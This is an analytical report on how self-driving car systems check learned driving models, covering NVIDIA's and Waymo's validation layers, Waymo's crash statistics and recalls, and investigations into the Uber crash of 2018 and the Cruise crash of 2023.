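Other accounts describe different rules. During a demonstration drive reported in RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. Spyrosoft, a software company that works with the platform, also describes an arbiter that compares two trajectories, followed by a final step called the Safety Force Field. This physics-based rule overrides either stack if its path would cause a collision. Ksenia Se of the newsletter *Turing Post*, who rode through San Francisco with NVIDIA's Ali Kani, reports a third arrangement, in which the classical stack blocks forbidden actions.

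Her example of a right turn on red where the law forbids it shows why the difference matters. Suppose the end-to-end model detects a gap in the traffic and proposes the turn with high confidence.

- If the evaluator looks only at confidence, the car turns.
- If an arbiter compares the two plans, the result depends on how it weighs legality against comfort.
- If the classical stack has a veto, the car waits.

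NVIDIA may well combine all three, but it has not published the evaluator's rule or its thresholds.

Confidence alone would be a poor test. In Cao and Bansal's simulation of a slippery road, the predictions of all the networks in the monitor agreed until the car crashed. A model can assign equally high confidence to an illegal turn if its training data contains many legal turns that look the same.

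The classical stack may also be a poor fallback in rare situations. Huang's rule hands it control when the learned model has low confidence, but NVIDIA promotes end-to-end driving partly because nobody can write rules for every rare situation. The classical stack may therefore be even less able to handle these cases than the learned model. This does little harm if it only has to slow down or stop, but it also needs to drive well if it has to take over halfway through a left turn across traffic. NVIDIA gives no rule for returning control, so it is unclear how the car avoids switching rapidly back and forth between the two stacks.

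In the CLA, the driver is the last backup. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a level 2 system that detects a failure returns control to the driver, while a more automated system must keep operating and reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

Se noticed some needless braking, brief hesitations and excessive politeness during the ride. The classical stack may have wrongly rejected safe proposals from the end-to-end model, or the model may have proposed the cautious behaviour itself. A passenger can't tell which happened, and no published data distinguishes the two causes.

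Alpamayo can also generate explanations of its actions in words, but this doesn't make it an interpretable action head, because an explanation may not match what produced the trajectory. Se herself questions whether the two match. A mismatch matters most when the explanation sounds convincing and the trajectory is wrong.

### The two designs side by side

| | Waymo | NVIDIA in the CLA |
|---|---|---|
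| Proposal model | Generative model with camera, lidar and radar input | End-to-end model in a car with cameras and radar |
| Check | AI-based layer that tests each trajectory | Classical driving stack and an evaluator |
| What the check reads | The trajectory, and probably the model's own objects, map and validation signals | The car's sensor data, through its own perception modules |
| Shared sensors | Probably | Yes, at least the cameras |
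| Shared learned features | Possibly | Apparently not, but unconfirmed |
| Final say | The validation layer | The evaluator or a later override, then the driver |
| Main gaps in disclosure | Response to a refusal; error rates | Decision rule; how often the classical stack takes over; error rates |

NVIDIA's two stacks look more independent in their software, but Waymo has more varied sensors. The CLA has no lidar, so low sun or dirt on a camera could cause errors in both stacks. Both also run on one main chip. For robotaxis, NVIDIA plans a platform with lidar and a second computer.

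NVIDIA's wording has also changed. In January 2026 the company described a "parallel classical safety stack". In June it described deterministic, rule-based guardrails for robotaxis, and by November its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* paired Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". NVIDIA may have changed only the label, but a description of the CLA from early 2026 may not fit later products.

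### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, and compares the number with what it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
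|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals account only for random variation in Waymo's count and treat the human rate as exact, so they understate the uncertainty. The reductions are still too large for chance to explain.

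The human crash rate is the less reliable part of the comparison. It comes from police reports, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the rate to account for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected injury crashes because its human rate is 6.71 per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 73%.

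Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably biases those two comparisons against its cars. But the company counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so the figure of three could rise. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, but Waymo calculates the updates itself. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

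This evidence is about the whole system: the sensors, maps, proposal model, validation layer and choice of where to operate. The table doesn't show how many crashes, if any, the validation layer prevented. To isolate that layer's effect, Waymo would have to report what would have happened without it, for example by replaying refused trajectories in simulation, as *WAtcher* did with its robot arm.

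Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the expected number (15 instead of 404), but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below (88 instead of 169). A check that braked needlessly would make the car more likely to be hit from behind, so false refusals could explain part of this difference. Human drivers who follow too closely could also explain part of it, and no software in the Waymo car can prevent that. The published totals don't show which vehicle hit which.

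### Recalls that don't name a layer

Specific faults can go unnoticed in an average crash rate. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it recalled the software of more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Austin's school district reported that violations continued after a first software fix.

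Passing a stopped school bus breaks traffic law, and Waymo's layer is supposed to catch such violations. The encoder may not have recognised the flashing lights, leaving both the planner and the layer without that information. The layer's version of the law may have been incomplete, or the layer may have wrongly determined that the car could proceed. These faults need different repairs, but the recall notices describe only the automated driving system as a whole and don't identify the component at fault. Some of the collisions with barriers also date from 2022, when the layer may not have existed in its present form.

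In January 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the child came out from behind a parked vehicle, and the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. If that account is right, a check that covers only visible road users could have accepted every trajectory planned before the child appeared. To do better, the check would need to reject speeds that leave no time to stop for someone still hidden, which would mean driving more slowly past every row of parked cars.

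Waymo's crash comparison leaves out school-bus violations that don't end in a crash. A regulator who waited for injuries would have learned of the fault much too late.

### What a Euro NCAP award tests

NVIDIA has no comparable record of driverless miles for the CLA. It points instead to the car's award from Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and rates their safety. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the CLA had the highest overall score of the 49 models Euro NCAP tested in 2025. Huang calls the CLA "the world's safest car", which goes further than the Euro NCAP result.

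The rating combines crash protection with tests of safety equipment, including automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping support and speed assistance. NVIDIA's software contributed to the safety-equipment part of the score. The rating is good evidence that the car protects its occupants and can respond to certain standard hazards. But a car can earn the award without driving itself across a city, and the categories Kani describes don't test whether an evaluator chooses correctly between two trajectories.

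Only standard equipment counts towards the award, whereas NVIDIA describes Mercedes-Benz's point-to-point assistance as a feature that buyers may be able to add at the factory or through an online store. The award is therefore not a result for the dual-stack system, although both involve the same car and some of the same software.

Certificates for NVIDIA's operating system and development processes have similar limits, because an evaluator that runs without faults can still choose the wrong trajectory. The ISO 26262 standard covers faults, such as a failed chip or a program that stops responding. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a system can also be dangerous while working as designed, for example if it fails to detect a pedestrian. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind.

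### The dispute over pure end-to-end driving

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi want to rely more heavily on a single network that turns raw sensor data into driving commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued for this approach in October 2025 with the example of a large puddle, which a human driver may avoid by briefly using the oncoming lane if it is empty. Engineers would struggle to specify how bad driving through the puddle is compared with entering the other lane, but a network can learn the trade-off from human drivers. Elluswamy also objects to separating perception from planning, because once a perception module has reduced an animal at the roadside to a position and a speed, the planner no longer has the cues that show whether the animal looks about to cross.

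NVIDIA makes a similar case for end-to-end driving, which it says avoids overcomplicated pipelines. Waymo accepts part of the argument. It has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, and prefers data to "brittle human priors". But it rejects relying on a single network with nothing to check its output. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car can't refresh the page after a mistake. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems, and they did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation.

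Elluswamy's argument is strong against building the proposal model out of hand-written modules but weaker against adding a check afterwards, because the network still sees the whole scene and can still propose driving around the puddle. The check does harm only when it rejects a good proposal, for instance because a fixed rule forbids crossing the centre line. The lower validation score with GuardLTF's basic rules showed that such rejections reduce performance. Waymo could use its own data to measure how much they do so on the road.

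Waymo also has a commercial interest here. Axios observes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with years of testing. Waymo's crash record shows that a system with a separate checking layer can be very safe, but not that the layer is necessary. Thirumalai's statement about pure end-to-end systems would be stronger evidence if Waymo published the comparison behind it.

A rival without such a layer could use road data to demonstrate its safety. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so the rival would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Those miles would have to be driverless, because a person ready to intervene would serve as the missing check.

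## Two crashes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

It is unclear from Waymo's recall notices which layer failed, but investigators have reconstructed two older crashes in enough detail to identify the layer. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Both cars used learned perception, but neither is known to have used a world model like today's, so the crashes are evidence about checks and backups rather than about world models.

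### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the Uber crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a modified Volvo XC90 driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a lit road at night. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a place without a crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

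Uber's software first classified each object and then predicted its path, partly from its class. It predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object, labelled "other", would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started the prediction again. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

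| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, changing several times | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
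| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It had slowed before the impact, mostly for a planned right turn. The sensors had detected her early enough, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown her walking into the car's path.

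### Why the software held back the brakes

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real and the operator could take over, but no alert sounded. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. If not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

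Together, these rules left almost no case in which the car would brake hard for a real obstacle. They defined an emergency as a collision that the permitted braking could not prevent. One second later the car would be closer, so the permitted braking could prevent the collision only if the obstacle had moved or the software had changed its prediction. This conclusion follows from the rules as the NTSB describes them. The agency itself made the narrower finding that refusing to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

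Uber told the investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was legitimate, since false alarms can easily outnumber real ones when hazards are rare. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't connect those collisions with the pause, but they show why engineers would want to avoid needless braking. The pause reduced false refusals but allowed more missed hazards, which it left to the operator.

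Removing the pause alone would not have saved the pedestrian. According to the NTSB's speed data, the car was about 22 m from her when the software detected the emergency. Even if it had started braking immediately, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because the software limited how quickly braking could increase. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Both estimates ignore any delay in the brakes. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because it then pulls up hard. Uber's software also intervened late, but its strongest permitted response was too weak to prevent the collision.

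### Two missing backups

Uber designed its system to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not resolve conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 cases, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo designed the system to respond to pedestrians. But a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research supports the result. A standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

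An independent check would have needed the pedestrian's position at successive moments and the car's speed, both of which Uber's sensors recorded. It would not have needed to label the pedestrian correctly. Braking for everything that moves sideways would cause too many false alarms, because cars change lanes all the time. The check could avoid many of these by waiting until a collision was close, provided it could then brake hard.

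The other backup was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The agency therefore named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

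The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though occasional checks in the year before the crash had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The operator in this crash had completed the same route 73 times, and the NTSB adds that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as failures become rarer.

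Layered control depends on a working backup, and in the Uber crash the backup failed. The software relied on a person to act during the one-second pause, but nothing in the car checked whether that person was watching.

### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it had made several changes:

- The software no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even if it could only soften an impact.
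- It kept an object's earlier positions when the class changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting commands.
- Each car carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. The company also reported no increase in false emergency braking. But it was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph. A slower car needs less room to stop, so fewer situations count as emergencies. The result therefore doesn't show that Uber could have removed the pause at the old speed.

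Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make developers' voluntary safety assessments mandatory and evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona examine each developer's safety plan before issuing a test permit. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, the state still had no such process.

### The first impact in San Francisco

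Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the second crash. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the analysis, along with a law firm's review of how the company had dealt with regulators. The Cruise car had no passengers and no safety driver. At a junction, a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit a woman who had stopped on the crosswalk and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

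| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane while the car is about 6.5 m from the point of impact |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | It starts to brake and steer away from an unidentified object |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
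| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent concludes that the first impact may have been unavoidable. It calculates that, to avoid the impact, the Cruise car would have had to request braking the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the danger was recognisable earlier. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it compared each path only with the Cruise car's own. If the car had braked when the Nissan hit her, it would have started about two seconds earlier than Exponent's calculation requires. Koopman's argument is convincing, although the car would have needed a rule for accidents in neighbouring lanes.

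### A backup based on a wrong position

The car's next action was a clearer failure of a backup. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem chose between remaining still and pulling over based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over often makes sense because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash, but it is the wrong response when a person is under the car.

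The software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid her from the relevant lidar sensors, except for a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a collision with the side of the car and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent identifies this error as the root cause of the second movement.

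The software did not recognise her as a person, but this did not affect this choice because it treated every non-vehicle object as a vulnerable road user. That rule made misclassification harmless, but it did not protect against the other kind of perception error.

A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map had the lane's edge wrong. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the first mistake.

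Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The manoeuvre worked as designed, but Simplex requires a backup that is safe when started from the machine's actual state, and the car's estimate of that state was wrong. This was probably also a common-mode failure, because the same unreliable tracking hampered the car's response before the impact and then contributed to the choice of the wrong backup.

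### What finally stopped the car

The pedestrian's body held the car back, and the car's left rear wheel began to turn at a different speed from the others. After about four seconds, the mismatch put the car into a degraded state, which made it stop. The monitor that detected the mismatch was meant to catch faults in the vehicle, not to detect people, but it limited the harm. Without it, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

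Wheel speed could reveal the problem only once the car was moving. To prevent the dragging, a check would have had to determine whether the space under and around the car was clear. A side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. A simpler check could have used stored detections to keep the car still, because the software had recognised a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before a collision and could no longer locate her. Exponent says an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

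Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving again. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second. Such a wait would cause few false refusals, because it would apply only after a collision.

### Pressure from both directions

Stranded robotaxis had blocked streets in San Francisco, and Cruise had received intense criticism for it. Koopman suggests that this may have led the designers to want the car to move so quickly, but the published investigations don't establish that it influenced the design.

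Pressure over needless braking is better documented. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for a separate recall, NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions in which Cruise cars had braked hard. NHTSA also investigated whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. Adjusting a single threshold can't address both concerns; as in the maze experiment, the system needs better information about the hazard.

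### The recall and the suspended permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere. The law firm found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before that meeting. Cruise's representatives tried to show a full video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm found no proof of intentional deception, but it relied on Cruise's staff and documents and did not interview the regulators. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*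 (2024).

In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company said the updated collision detection subsystem would have kept the car stationary after the October impact. The recall filing mentions no new sensor or separate check, so the new version may still have depended on the same object tracking.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so ordinary road testing would probably not have revealed the fault. Engineers might have found it by asking what the car would do if it misjudged the position of an impact.
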